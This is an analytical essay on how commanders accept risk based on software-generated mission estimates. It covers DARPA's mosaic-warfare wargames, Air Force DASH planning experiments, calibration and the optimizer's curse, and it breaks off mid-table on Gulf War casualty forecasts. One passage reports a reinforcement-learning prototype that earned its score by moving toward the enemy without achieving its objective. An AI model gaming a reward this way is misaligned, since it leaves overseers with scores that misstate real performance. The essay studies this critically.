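# How military commanders accept risk on the basis of machine-generated estimates

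## What a commander accepts when accepting a risk

Military commanders routinely approve operations that may fail or may kill civilians or people on their own side. The US armed forces call this risk acceptance, which means that someone with the authority to accept a stated risk decides to go ahead despite it. Suppose a commander has to silence an enemy radar site and receives a plan, known as a course of action (COA), that sends eighteen drones and two crewed aircraft against it. The plan carries the label "80% chance of success, 5% losses, 2 civilian deaths expected". The commander must approve or refuse it.

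A human staff could have written that label, but in mosaic warfare, software would compute it. Mosaic warfare is a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which many small, mostly uncrewed units combine and recombine quickly for each task. People set the goals and decide how much risk to take, while software called the control system assigns units to tasks and proposes courses of action. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) acknowledged in *Mosaic Warfare*, a DARPA-sponsored study, that the underlying systems did not yet exist.

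Of the three figures on the label, the 80% is a probability and the other two are averages. The 80% has no meaning until someone defines success, which could be destroying the radar or keeping it off the air for six hours. If the same force flew the same mission many times, it would lose an average of one aircraft in twenty, and an average of two civilians would die per mission.

The same average can describe very different risks. Two expected deaths may mean that almost every strike of this kind kills between one and three people, or that nine strikes in ten kill nobody and the tenth kills twenty. Losses may also depend on whether the mission succeeds. If a mission has an 80% chance of success, and the force loses 1% of its aircraft when it succeeds and 21% when it fails, the average loss is 5% (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5). A commander with 20 aircraft who expects to lose one whatever happens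 has misread that estimate, because a failed mission would lose about four.

### Risk to mission and risk to force

The U.S. Army's command and control manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines risk broadly as the exposure of someone or something valued to danger, harm or loss. For choosing among courses of action, the Army uses two narrower terms. Risk to mission is the danger that the operation will not achieve its objective, and risk to force is the danger to the commander's own people and equipment. The 80% on the label implies a 20% risk to mission, and the 5% describes risk to force.

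Reducing the risk to the mission often increases the risk to the force. Sending a crewed aircraft closer to a radar might raise both the chance of hitting the radar and the chance of losing the crew. The Army asks commanders to balance protecting the force against accepting the risks the mission requires, and to weigh both against the expected benefit.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the same two terms in their manual on joint risk analysis, which covers the armed forces as a whole. *Risk Hindered Decision Making*, a 2022 essay in The Strategy Bridge about an earlier edition of the manual, dismissed both as "legacy terms or fallacies" and found only one axiom in the manual's 49 pages worth keeping: accept no unnecessary risk. That criticism concerns long-running competition between states, where it can be hard to name the mission that might fail. The distinction still seems useful for a single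 strike, because it keeps a planner from raising the chance of success by accepting losses that nobody has examined.

Civilian deaths fit neither "risk to force" nor "risk to mission", because civilians are not part of the force and a strike can destroy its target while killing twenty of them. Army doctrine addresses them in other ways. Its general definition of risk is broad enough to include them, commanders must weigh "civil considerations" among other circumstances, and the Army wants higher commanders to identify and reduce "ethical risk" as far as they can before they assign a task. But civilian harm has no named category alongside the other two. The US military estimates it through a separate procedure, with its own methods and errors.

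### Who may accept a risk, and when

Risk acceptance is one of the seven principles of mission command, the U.S. Army's approach to command, in which commanders state the purpose of an operation and leave subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The Army warns officers not to try to guard against every perceived threat, and notes that the riskiest course of action may offer the greatest opportunity. One of its examples is a frontal attack with heavy losses that pins the enemy in place while other units go around. It also warns that waiting for perfect intelligence may increase the risk or mean losing the chance to act. So the commander who refuses the strike on the radar still accepts a risk, because the radar stays on and endangers anyone who flies past it next week.

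The Army distinguishes accepting risk from gambling, which it defines as risking the force "without a reasonable level of information about the outcome". This definition does not depend on the size of the risk. A commander may deliberately accept a 40% chance of success if the estimate is well founded and the purpose is worth it, but approving a mission on an 80% estimate that nobody has good grounds for is gambling. The central difficulty with machine-generated estimates is that a number on a screen looks like information about the outcome, but whether it is depends on how the software produced it and how accurate its earlier estimates were.

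Joint doctrine similarly describes risk management as leading to decisions that "balance risk cost with mission benefits" (Joint Publication 3-0, 2022, quoted in a U.S. Army article on the subject). The Griffon 108's *Enhance Decision Making* paraphrases the steps in the Army's risk manual. Planners assess the hazards, develop controls to reduce them, and then reassess to determine the residual risk. The commander at the appropriate level decides how much risk is tolerable in the situation and then accepts or refuses the residual risk.

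In the radar case, planners might add decoys to draw fire, or move the strike to an hour when fewer people are near the site. The label should describe the plan after those changes, because otherwise the commander is judging a plan that nobody intends to carry out. A summary of Army principles on DVIDS, the military's media service, includes the rule against unnecessary risk that the critic of the joint manual wanted to keep. Under that rule, if another COA offers the same chance of success and the same losses with one expected civilian death, the second death is unnecessary, however much risk the commander is willing to tolerate.

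The seriousness of a risk helps determine how senior the person accepting it must be. The Army holds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so a colonel who lets a captain approve strikes still answers for them. The manual has commanders delegate to deputies, subordinate commanders and staff members. It does not list software, so a commander who in practice lets a program decide has not handed the decision to anyone who can be accountable for it.

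### Three judgments behind one approval

A commander who approves the plan judges how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be, and whether the purpose justifies the risk. These three judgments are easy to mistake for one because a single yes or no expresses them all.

Likelihood is a question of fact, so an estimate of it can be wrong, and a long enough record of missions can reveal the error.

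The severity of a loss is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of value. The label is 5% whether the aircraft at risk is a cheap drone or a jet with a crew aboard. This difference mattered to players in a series of wargames that Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019) reviewed in *Mosaic Warfare*, an article that shares its title with the later study. Players regarded the loss of a low-cost drone as an acceptable gamble, and they sent drones to probe defenses where they would not have risked an advanced fighter. Paschkewitz managed the study of the concept at DARPA, so this is an insider's account, but the finding is unsurprising.

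Whether a risk is justified depends on the purpose of the operation. Destroying an enemy radar may be worth a great deal if a landing force must pass it tomorrow, but almost nothing if three other radars cover the same water. A commander cannot determine this value from data on past strikes, because it depends on the aims of the campaign and on what the commander is prepared to do to achieve them.

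In mosaic warfare, the commander judges whether a risk is justified, and a model estimates the likelihood of success. In one of the wargame series that Jensen and Paschkewitz describe, humans defined the objectives and the risk, and a machine controller turned that guidance into options. Clark and colleagues propose that the control system use machine learning to predict how likely a course of action is to succeed, because a detailed conventional model may take minutes when the decision must be made in seconds. They distinguish this kind of AI from software that would set its own tasks and approve its own plans.

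A commander cannot judge whether a strike is justified without knowing how likely it is to work, so the moral judgment and the factual estimate are not fully separate. Suppose the commander decides that an 80% chance of silencing the radar is worth two expected civilian deaths, but the true chance is 60%. The commander has conscientiously applied their own values to the wrong odds, and may have had no way to notice the error.

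### Calibration and discrimination

One mission cannot show whether an estimate of 80% was right, because a strike with an 80% chance of success still fails one time in five. Only a record of many estimates can be tested, and that record can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 80% of the missions rated at 80% should succeed. Suppose a forecaster rates 100 missions at 80% and 60 of them succeed. Commanders who relied on those ratings expected 20 failures and got 40. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because if each mission had an independent 80% chance, 60 or fewer would succeed only about four times in a million. With only ten missions the evidence would be much weaker, since six or fewer would succeed about 12% of the time even if the ratings were right. A unit that flies ten such missions in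 a campaign may never find out that its estimates were badly off.

Discrimination is the ability of an estimate to separate the cases that turn out well from those that turn out badly. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. If 60% of all missions succeed, someone who says "60%" every time will be right on average but won't help a commander choose between two plans. The table applies four ways of forecasting to the same 100 invented missions.

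| Stated chance of success | Missions that succeed | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all 100 | 60 | No | No |
| 60% for all 100 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 90% for one half, 30% for the other | 45 of 50, and 15 of 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 95% for one half, 65% for the other | 45 of 50, and 15 of 50 | No | Yes |

The forecaster in the bottom row sorts the missions exactly as well as the one in the row above, so a commander who only wants the better of two plans will choose well. But the bottom row's forecasts can mislead a commander who approves any mission with at least a 60% chance of success. Given forecasts of 95% and 65%, that commander approves all 100 missions, and 40 fail. Given forecasts of 90% and 30%, the same commander approves 50, and five fail. Discrimination is enough to rank plans, but deciding whether even the best plan is good enough to carry out, for a given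 loss of life, also requires calibration.

### Chance and uncertainty about the model

Even a well-calibrated estimate of 80% can reflect two different states of knowledge. In the first, the uncertainty comes from chance, which the U.S. Army uses to mean unexpected events beyond the control of friendly forces. The Army pairs chance with friction, the obstacles that make even simple tasks hard to carry out. A missile motor may fail, or a cloud may cover the target at the wrong moment. Planners who understand the situation perfectly will still face such problems, and at best can say how often they occur.

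The other is uncertainty about the model, that is, whether its assumptions about the world are right. In the command process that Clark and colleagues describe, the commander selects an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness before the control system proposes anything. A probability computed from that estimate is reliable only if the estimate is accurate. They also remark that some unfamiliar courses of action may have a lower probability of success than traditional tactics and yet work better in practice, because the enemy would not expect them. If so, the computed probability omits the effect of surprise, which matters a great deal in war.

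The Allied landing in Sicily in July 1943, which the Army recounts in the same manual, had both kinds. Winds of up to 40 knots blew American paratroopers far from their drop zones, and the force of 3,400 took heavy losses before anyone reached the ground. Bad weather is a matter of chance, and a planner with good records could have estimated its likelihood. The fighting that followed would have been much harder to model. Small scattered groups attacked whatever was nearby, the defenders mistook each group for a strong formation, and the most exaggerated German reports put the attackers at ten times their real number. The operation succeeded, though an estimate that assumed paratroopers must assemble before they can fight would have rated it close to lost after the drop.

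In one version of the radar strike, planners know the enemy's defenses well and the plan works 80% of the time. In another, there is an 80% chance that their picture of the defenses is correct, in which case the plan works 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is wrong, in which case the plan works 20% of the time. The overall chance of success is the same (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8), and so is the label. Another reconnaissance flight would add nothing in the first version, but in the second it could show the commander whether the picture is correct, so it may be worth the delay.

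The two versions also differ when missions repeat. If ten strikes depend only on chance, about eight will succeed, but if all ten are planned from the same mistaken picture of the enemy, most will fail together. Clark and colleagues want the control system to support very junior leaders with hardly any staff, and many of them could be working from the same model at the same time. Each would see an 80% label. The senior commander responsible for all ten strikes would face a one-in-five chance that most of them fail, and could not learn this from the labels.

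## How mosaic warfare software turns risk tolerance into a plan

In mosaic warfare, the commander begins by giving the control system a task and a risk tolerance, the level of risk the commander will accept for that task. This starts the process that produces a label such as "80% chance of success". Clark and colleagues call this arrangement "human command" and "machine control", but the two are not fully separate, because the machine's calculations depend on a human guess about the enemy.

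### From task order to course of action

The commander types a task order into a computer. In the wargames that Clark and colleagues ran to test the concept, each order gave the task's nature, context, priority, timing and location, and the risk tolerance. The commander also selects an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The control system identifies the units it can communicate with, and the commander decides which of them to make available. If jamming cuts off half the drones near the enemy radar, the software plans with the other half.

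The control system then runs a kind of auction, which the study compares to the way a ride-sharing app matches drivers with passengers. The system takes the tasks in order of priority and queries the available units. Each unit "bids" by sending back data about itself, and the quality of the bid depends on factors such as distance from the target, speed, material condition and likelihood of success.

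So estimates of success affect the plan before the commander sees it. Auctions also create a bias, because they tend to pick bidders whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten identical drones each have a 70% chance of success, and their estimates are off by up to ten percentage points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 78%. The same bias can arise when software compares thousands of plans and offers the one with the best score.

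The control system then simulates combinations of units and tactics and proposes one or more courses of action, each specifying the force, its movements and its tactics. The commander checks whether these fit the strategy. If none does, the commander changes the task order and runs the system again. Once the commander approves a plan, the units carry it out and report back when they finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as an unexpected enemy force appearing.

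### The guess about the enemy

In the wargames, "overmatch" was the ratio of a force's strength to the enemy's in an engagement. Commanders who wanted less risk asked for more overmatch. Suppose the commander in the radar case estimates the enemy's strength at 20 and wants an overmatch of 1.5. The control system assembles a force with a strength of 30. If the enemy's strength is actually 30, the two sides are equal, and the commander has accepted much more risk than intended.

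Clark and colleagues say one advantage of mosaic warfare is that commanders can match forces closely to tasks and avoid "unnecessary overmatch", which frees units for other work. But some of that surplus protects against bad intelligence, so the more closely the software fits the force to the estimate, the more the plan depends on the estimate being right. A cautious staff that sent a force of 40 against the same radar would still have had an advantage of 4 to 3.

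A South Korean proposal has the same dependence. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) warn that plans built on an inaccurate assessment of the enemy's likely actions may fail and put troops at greater risk. They hope AI will improve the assessment, in which case a machine's estimate would replace the human one.

The software in the wargames let players change the enemy estimate and see how the proposals changed, so a commander can at least find out how much the guess matters. If a plan still works against an enemy 50% stronger than estimated, the commander can worry less about the accuracy of the intelligence. But rerunning the calculation doesn't show which estimate is correct, and a commander who wants a better score can enter a weaker enemy.

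### The three wargames

Clark and colleagues set their three wargames around 2035. In the first, US forces evacuated civilians and supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo against an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies. In the third and hardest, they attacked a network of sensors and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

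Each game compared a Traditional team, which planned by hand with a projected version of today's forces, with a Mosaic team of roughly equal total capability. The Mosaic team had a command cell and three planning cells, and the planning cells used a simplified stand-in for the control system. People may have done some of the stand-in's work, because Jensen and Paschkewitz, describing the same series, write that a facilitation cell of human experts and machine planning aides replicated the machine controller.

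The organizers scripted the enemy's actions and decided when to change the script in response to the players. They calculated the results of each turn with a deterministic model, which always gives the same result for the same inputs. This let them replay turns later and see what other choices would have produced, but it removed chance from the game.

For each turn, the stand-in offered three courses of action and gave each a unitless "figure of merit", which combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the force met the criteria in the task order. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this number was not a true measure of capability, but players focused on it when choosing among the three.

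Combining effectiveness and fit into one score can hide the most important difference between plans. If the two had equal weight, a plan that scored 0.9 for effectiveness and 0.5 for fit would tie with one that scored 0.5 for effectiveness and 0.9 for fit, although the first might be far more likely to destroy the radar. The score also did not correspond to a chance of success or a number of losses, so it could at most rank the three plans.

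Players tended to accept the proposals "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the stand-in, which had none of the modeling and simulation of a real control system and used very basic descriptions of the units. Players therefore had little to examine. But they often questioned plans with unfamiliar combinations of units, and some asked for details of how a force would operate that the stand-in could not provide. This experiment does not show how well people question machine output in general.

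The rules also barred players from putting together their own plans. A player who rejected all three options had to revise the task order and try again. The organizers wanted to keep commanders from falling back on habits that an enemy could predict. That is a sensible aim for testing a new concept, but a commander in a real war who has good reason to distrust the software would need a way to plan without it.

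### Higher losses for more attacks

The third wargame is the clearest example of risk tolerance in practice. The Mosaic team began with many attacks at once, accepting less overmatch and higher losses in each. It then concentrated on the main missile sites, using greater overmatch to raise the chance of success where it mattered most. After damaging those sites, it returned to a wide range of attacks that were each less likely to succeed.

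The Mosaic team lost more units than the Traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and together they cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's losses. Like the Mosaic team, the Traditional team began with simultaneous attacks, but it lost units it could not spare, switched to attacking one objective at a time, and did not achieve its goals before the game ended. The Mosaic team reached its objectives after two of the three phases.

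This is reasonable evidence that a force with many cheap units gives a commander more freedom to take risks, but it is weaker evidence for the software. The Mosaic cells had more people in total than the Traditional team, which may explain some of their extra activity. The Traditional team had no comparable planning tool, and Clark and colleagues concede that it might have planned faster with one. The games also assumed that engineers had solved the concept's main problems in logistics, communications, AI-enabled control and autonomous systems. They had no live opponent, so they could not test whether the complexity of mosaic forces would confuse an enemy commander, which is central to the theory.

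### Whether the trust was deserved

The study's first hypothesis was that commanders "can achieve trust" in the control system's proposals. Clark and colleagues expect commanders to scrutinize every recommendation at first, then become more willing to accept them as the system builds a record of good performance. The system would begin as an adviser and might later manage the execution of tasks. Explanations would also help build trust, particularly for machine learning models, whose predictions are hard to trace back to the data.

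A commander learns to trust a new staff officer in much the same way, and a good record is probably the best basis for trust. But the record has to include what the system predicted as well as what happened. If commanders approve only the plans that look best to them, the record also won't show how the rejected plans would have turned out.

The study's proposed explanations are less reassuring. Players wanted to know what communications a plan required, how the force would maneuver, and how much each unit contributed. Those details would help an officer notice that a plan depends on a radio link the enemy can jam, but they would not show how the software arrived at 80% or how often its earlier estimates of 80% had come true.

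The wargames could not supply such a record. The figure of merit was not a probability, so there was no forecast to compare with the results, and the results came from a simplified model run against a scripted opponent. The games showed that players would trust the stand-in under those conditions, but not whether it deserved that trust. Players might have accepted a stand-in with badly wrong estimates just as readily.

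*The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark's 2021 restatement of the argument, still calls for software that tells commanders how likely each plan is to succeed. The wargame evidence it cites concerns how quickly the Mosaic teams completed tasks.

### What the Air Force has tested

The US Air Force has since tested real planning software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). DASH belongs to the Air Force's own command and control program, but it is one of the closest public tests of the work the control system is meant to do. Developer teams have about two weeks to build a tool for one planning step, and then military operators try it in a simulated battle.

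The first experiment, in April 2025, tested software that lists the possible actions against a target. Operators worked through one scenario without the software and a similar one with it. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that decisions took a seventh of the time and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as humans.

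DASH-2 followed in August, with tools that matched weapons to targets. Evaluators measured speed, quantity and quality. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reported that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. A tool that produced 6,000 solutions at 70% validity would leave its users with 1,800 invalid ones to find, and these would be hard to spot. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reported that Major General Robert Claude described subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

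In the DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, software generated complete courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tool achieved 97% "viability and tactical validity", compared with 48% for human planners, who took about 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the humans worked under deliberate stress on problems outside their normal training, that the winning company had carefully reformatted the briefing material for its software, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Even so, the gap is large, and it suggests that software can already assemble workable plans from unfamiliar material better than hurried people can.

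A plan is valid if its parts fit together, with enough fuel for the aircraft and weapons that suit the target. The 97% validity rate is therefore not a 97% chance of success, and a valid plan against a strong defense might still fail more often than it succeeds. One DASH-3 participant called some of the outputs "80% solutions", meaning good starting points that needed more work. A commander could misread that phrase as an 80% chance of success.

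After DASH-2, Ohlund said that the next experiment would help "illuminate risk", and he later listed risk among the factors that the DASH-3 tools considered. The published accounts do not report that anyone compared a tool's stated probability with how often its plans worked. Some of the probabilities came from documents prepared before the experiment. Humans and software received the same 20 or so pages, including spreadsheets with each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. DASH-3 therefore tested how well planners used those figures, but not whether the figures were accurate. The weapons data were unclassified approximations, and organizers added the effects of weather by hand.

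In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in sequence. One program listed possible actions, a second matched weapons to them and a third built the full plan. An officer quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken. Linking tools also compounds their mistakes. If each of three programs were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73% of the time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way, and the early trends he described concerned speed and the number of viable options (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), which summarizes a later DASH, covers operators' workload and a faster way of buying software.

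### Risk tolerance as a set of weights

Research at the U.S. Army Cyber Institute comes closer to the simulation step that Clark and colleagues describe. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) presents a prototype that would let a small-unit leader rehearse a plan in a simulator or ask for a better one. Like the control system in mosaic warfare, the prototype starts from a human assessment of where the enemy is.

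To generate plans, AGAMOTTO uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn more points. Corbett tested it on a simulated fight between two squads of about ten soldiers in a mock village at Fort Irwin, California. The points amount to a risk tolerance in numerical form:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed | −5 |
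| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| A move closer to the enemy | +0.002 |

A squad that kills all ten enemies earns 9.5 points. If nine of its own ten soldiers die, it loses 4.5 and finishes with 5, while a squad that stays where it is scores about zero. Losing nine soldiers to destroy an enemy squad therefore scores higher than not fighting. Few commanders would accept that trade for an ordinary objective, although some might if the objective were important enough. The table has no entry for civilians, even though the fight takes place in a village.

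These were Corbett's first settings for a prototype, not proposed Army policy, and they did not produce a usable plan. In the baseline test, the squad averaged 7.75 points after nearly four hours of training, but it killed no enemies and lost no soldiers. Corbett thinks the software settled too early on behavior that was only locally good. According to the table, moves toward the enemy could earn up to 10 points over a full run of 5,000 steps, more than destroying the enemy squad, so the soldiers probably earned most of their points by walking toward the enemy. As with the figure of merit, a high score did not mean that the force would accomplish its mission.

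Corbett now proposes to start the training from the leader's plan, so that the software improves on a human example. This may well save time, but it would make the result less independent of the leader it is meant to advise. He also wants the system to show a range of outcomes for different enemy routes, intentions and strengths, which would let the leader see the guess about the enemy. The Army's command systems cannot yet display such uncertainty effectively, and Corbett has not yet tested the tool with users.

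*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a proposal from two researchers at the National Defense University, would extend this use of weights to command as a whole. It argues that human approval of a strike comes too late, because by then algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. This criticism applies to the process in the CSBA study, where the software discards all but a few courses of action before the commander sees them. The paper's alternative, SYNTHComm, would build the commander's intent and limits into the software from the start.

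The Breaking Defense essay explains this with an analogy to sound. Slowly changing parts of a system's behavior, such as the mission's objectives, are low frequencies, and quick reactions to events are high ones. A weighting function works like an equalizer, strengthening or weakening each according to the mission's priorities, the conditions and the "acceptable risk". Responsibility would then extend to the people who design and adjust the system.

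Annett and Giordano are right that a final yes or no gives the commander limited control. But they present a concept without test results, and they don't explain how to convert a limit such as "no more than two expected civilian deaths" into weights. AGAMOTTO's table shows how easily plausible weights can imply a trade-off that nobody intended. In the third wargame, the Mosaic team changed its risk tolerance twice in one scenario as its objectives changed. SYNTHComm's weights could also change with conditions, but someone would have to decide in advance which conditions justify accepting more deaths.

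## How models estimate mission success and losses

Software that gives a plan an 80% chance of success usually derives that figure from other estimates, such as the chance that a drone finds the radar, the chance that its missile works, and the number of aircraft the defenders can shoot down on the way. Analysts multiply the probabilities of successive steps, look up weapons in tables, calculate losses with equations, or simulate the battle many times. A single estimate may combine all of these methods.

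### Kill chains and weapons tables

A kill chain is the sequence of steps that ends in the destruction of a target. Suppose the strike on the radar has six steps: find the site, identify it, track it, launch a missile, hit the site and destroy it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier steps have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). At 90% per step, it succeeds 53% of the time. A planner who assumes 95% per step when the true rate is 90% therefore overestimates the strike's chance of success by about 20 percentage points. To reach the 80% on the label, six equally reliable steps would each need to succeed more than 96% of the time.

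The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Clear weather makes a drone more likely both to find the radar and to track it, so multiplying the averages for all weather would underestimate the strike's chance of success.

For the last links, planners can use munitions effectiveness tables, which list the chance that a weapon will do a given amount of damage to a type of target. The spreadsheets in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment served the same purpose. These probabilities depend heavily on accuracy, which analysts often express as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the weapons land. If misses are normally distributed around the aimpoint, with the same spread in every direction, the chance of landing within a distance R is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

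Suppose a missile must land within 10 meters of the radar to destroy it. With a CEP of 10 meters, one missile has a 50% chance of destroying the radar and three have an 87.5% chance. If the CEP in combat is 20 meters, one missile has a 16% chance and three have only 41%. Both figures for three missiles assume that each missile hits or misses independently, but if someone has entered the wrong coordinates, all three will miss.

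### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published what are still the best-known equations for combat losses. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. Each side then loses units in proportion to the number of enemies firing at it:

dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

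It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the fight. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. A side with half as many units as its opponent needs each of them to be four times as effective to match its strength.

The law also gives the winner's losses. The control system sent a force of 30 against an estimated enemy strength of 20. If these are numbers of equally effective units that fight to the end, the larger side has √(30² − 20²) ≈ 22.4 units left, so it loses about 7.6. If the enemy actually has 25 units, the larger side loses 13.4. If the enemy has 20 units but each is only a tenth as effective as expected, it loses 0.7. The larger side wins in all three cases, but its losses vary by a factor of 20, so an estimate that correctly predicts the winner can still be badly wrong about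 casualties.

The equations leave out a great deal, including hiding, panic and retreat, and they assume that every surviving unit can fire at the enemy. Analysts have long argued about whether such models are any good, though Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver complained in *Combat Modeling Issues* that people too often used labels such as "Lanchester models" as litmus tests instead of discussing the substance.

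### Simulation and shared causes

A Monte Carlo simulation plays out the same battle many times with random numbers. If a missile has a 90% chance of launching properly, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and counts anything below 0.9 as a success. It does the same for the other events. If the strike destroys the radar in 800 of 1,000 runs, the estimated chance of destroying it is 80%.

The margin of error from random sampling is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.25 points with 100,000. The extra runs measure more precisely what happens in the model, but they don't correct the error caused by a wrong launch probability.

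The advantage of simulation is that it can represent causes that affect many units at once, provided someone thinks to include them. Suppose a plan uses ten packages of drones, each with an 80% chance of success, and at least six must succeed. If they succeed or fail independently, the plan fails about 3% of the time. Now suppose the enemy jams the area 10% of the time, and jamming cuts every package's chance of success to 10%. To keep the average at 80%, each package must have about an 88% chance when there is no jamming. The plan now fails about 10% of the time, although each package's average chance of success is still 80%.

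Sending more drones hardly helps against jamming. With 20 packages and the same need for six successes, the independent plan almost never fails, but the plan exposed to jamming still fails 9.9% of the time. This is a serious problem for mosaic warfare, which relies on large numbers of cheap units to make up for individual losses. Clark and colleagues expect better enemy electronic warfare to limit communications in future wars. A control system that treated the drones' failures as independent would greatly overstate the value of large numbers.

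### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The bias in the drone auction is one case of a general problem. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Chance makes some estimates too high and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be one that is too high.

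The effect grows with the number of options. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 100 options, it would be about 2.5. So if 100 plans all have a true 70% chance of success, and the estimates err with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 83% on average.

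The disappointment is smaller when the options' true chances of success differ, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in 2007 when they corrected an error in their simulation. Suppose the true chances of the 100 plans also vary around 70% with a standard deviation of five points. The plan with the highest estimate will show about 88% and have a true chance of about 79%. Choosing it is still about nine points better than choosing an average plan, although its estimate is about nine points too high.

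The remedy is to move each estimate toward the average for similar plans, and to move it further when the estimates are less reliable. In the last example, halving the distance from the average turns 88% into 79%. Smith and Winkler used a statistical method for this called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A 2007 paper also used it, as its coauthor recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. To use the method, analysts must know how large the errors usually are, which they can learn only by comparing earlier estimates with results.

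### The Sparrow missile in tests and in combat

American fighters in Vietnam carried the AIM-7 Sparrow, a radar-guided missile. A contributor to the online forum thread *AIM-7 Sparrow* cites the historian Marshall Michel for a 71% success rate in tests. The combat record is much better documented than this second-hand figure. In *Promise and Reality*, Higby (2005) counted 26 kills from 321 shots (8%) with radar-guided missiles, mostly Sparrows, in 1965–68, and 30 from 276 (11%) in 1971–73.

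In a chain of six equal links, overall success would fall from 71% to 8% if each link's success rate fell from about 94% to 66%, so no single link had to fail completely to cause such a drop. Several links were weaker in combat. According to CSBA's *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, designers had expected fighters to fire their missiles at high-altitude Soviet bombers from ten nautical miles or more away. In Vietnam the targets were agile fighters mixed in among American aircraft, and crews usually had to fly close enough to identify them by eye. By then, according to an Air Force report quoted in *Against the MiGs in Vietnam*, the target was sometimes outside the range or position in which the missile would work. Higby adds that Sparrows often malfunctioned, and that their guidance radar warned the enemy pilot to take evasive action.

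*All the Missiles Work* (Fino 2010) describes a dogfight on May 14, 1967 in which an F-4 crew got behind a MiG but could not get a radar lock. As the MiG turned toward them, the pilot fired a Sparrow anyway. Its motor never ignited, and it fell to the ground. Minutes later the crew got behind another MiG, apparently with a radar lock, and fired from a mile away, but that missile also fell to the ground. A test rate measures how often the missile works when the crew launches it properly, while the combat rate also includes improper launches like the first shot.

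In 1968 the US Navy appointed Captain Frank Ault to review its air-to-air missile systems. Naval Air Systems Command's resulting *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) put the chance of a kill with air-to-air missiles generally at about one in ten firing attempts. Ault's teams followed the missiles from the factory through storage, shipboard handling and combat to the repair shop, and a five-day symposium identified just over 200 problems. During the three-month review, the Navy fired another 12 Sparrows in combat without shooting anything down.

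A low success rate does not show which part of the process to fix. During the Vietnam War, the Navy and the Air Force both recognized that their results were worse than expected, but they disagreed about the cause (NDU Press, 2020). Duddy (2025) reports in *Air-to-Air missile reliability problems during the air war over North Vietnam* that modest design improvements during the war did little to help.

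By the 1991 Gulf War, the Sparrow had improved considerably, but its success still depended on who used it and how. Higby counts 24 kills from 88 shots (27%), while CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* gives 51%. In Higby's count, Air Force F-15s scored 23 kills from 67 shots (34%), and Navy and Marine fighters scored one from 21 (5%). The F-15s had equipment that helped identify enemy aircraft at long range, radar planes gave crews a better picture of the battle, and Iraqi pilots did not try to evade. Someone filling in a weapons table after the war could have defended any of these four rates, but none would necessarily apply to an enemy who maneuvered.

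### Forecasts of US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War

Before the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait, officials and outside experts published or briefed many forecasts of American casualties. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the most prominent. In the end, about 150 Americans died in combat and fewer than 500 were wounded.

| Source of forecast | Date | Forecast of US casualties |
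|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Security Council, according to the press | September 1990 | 20,000–30,000 dead and wounded |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | 4,000–10,000, with 1,000 dead in the lower case |
| Medical staff of US Central Command | December 1990 | 20,000, including 7,000 killed |
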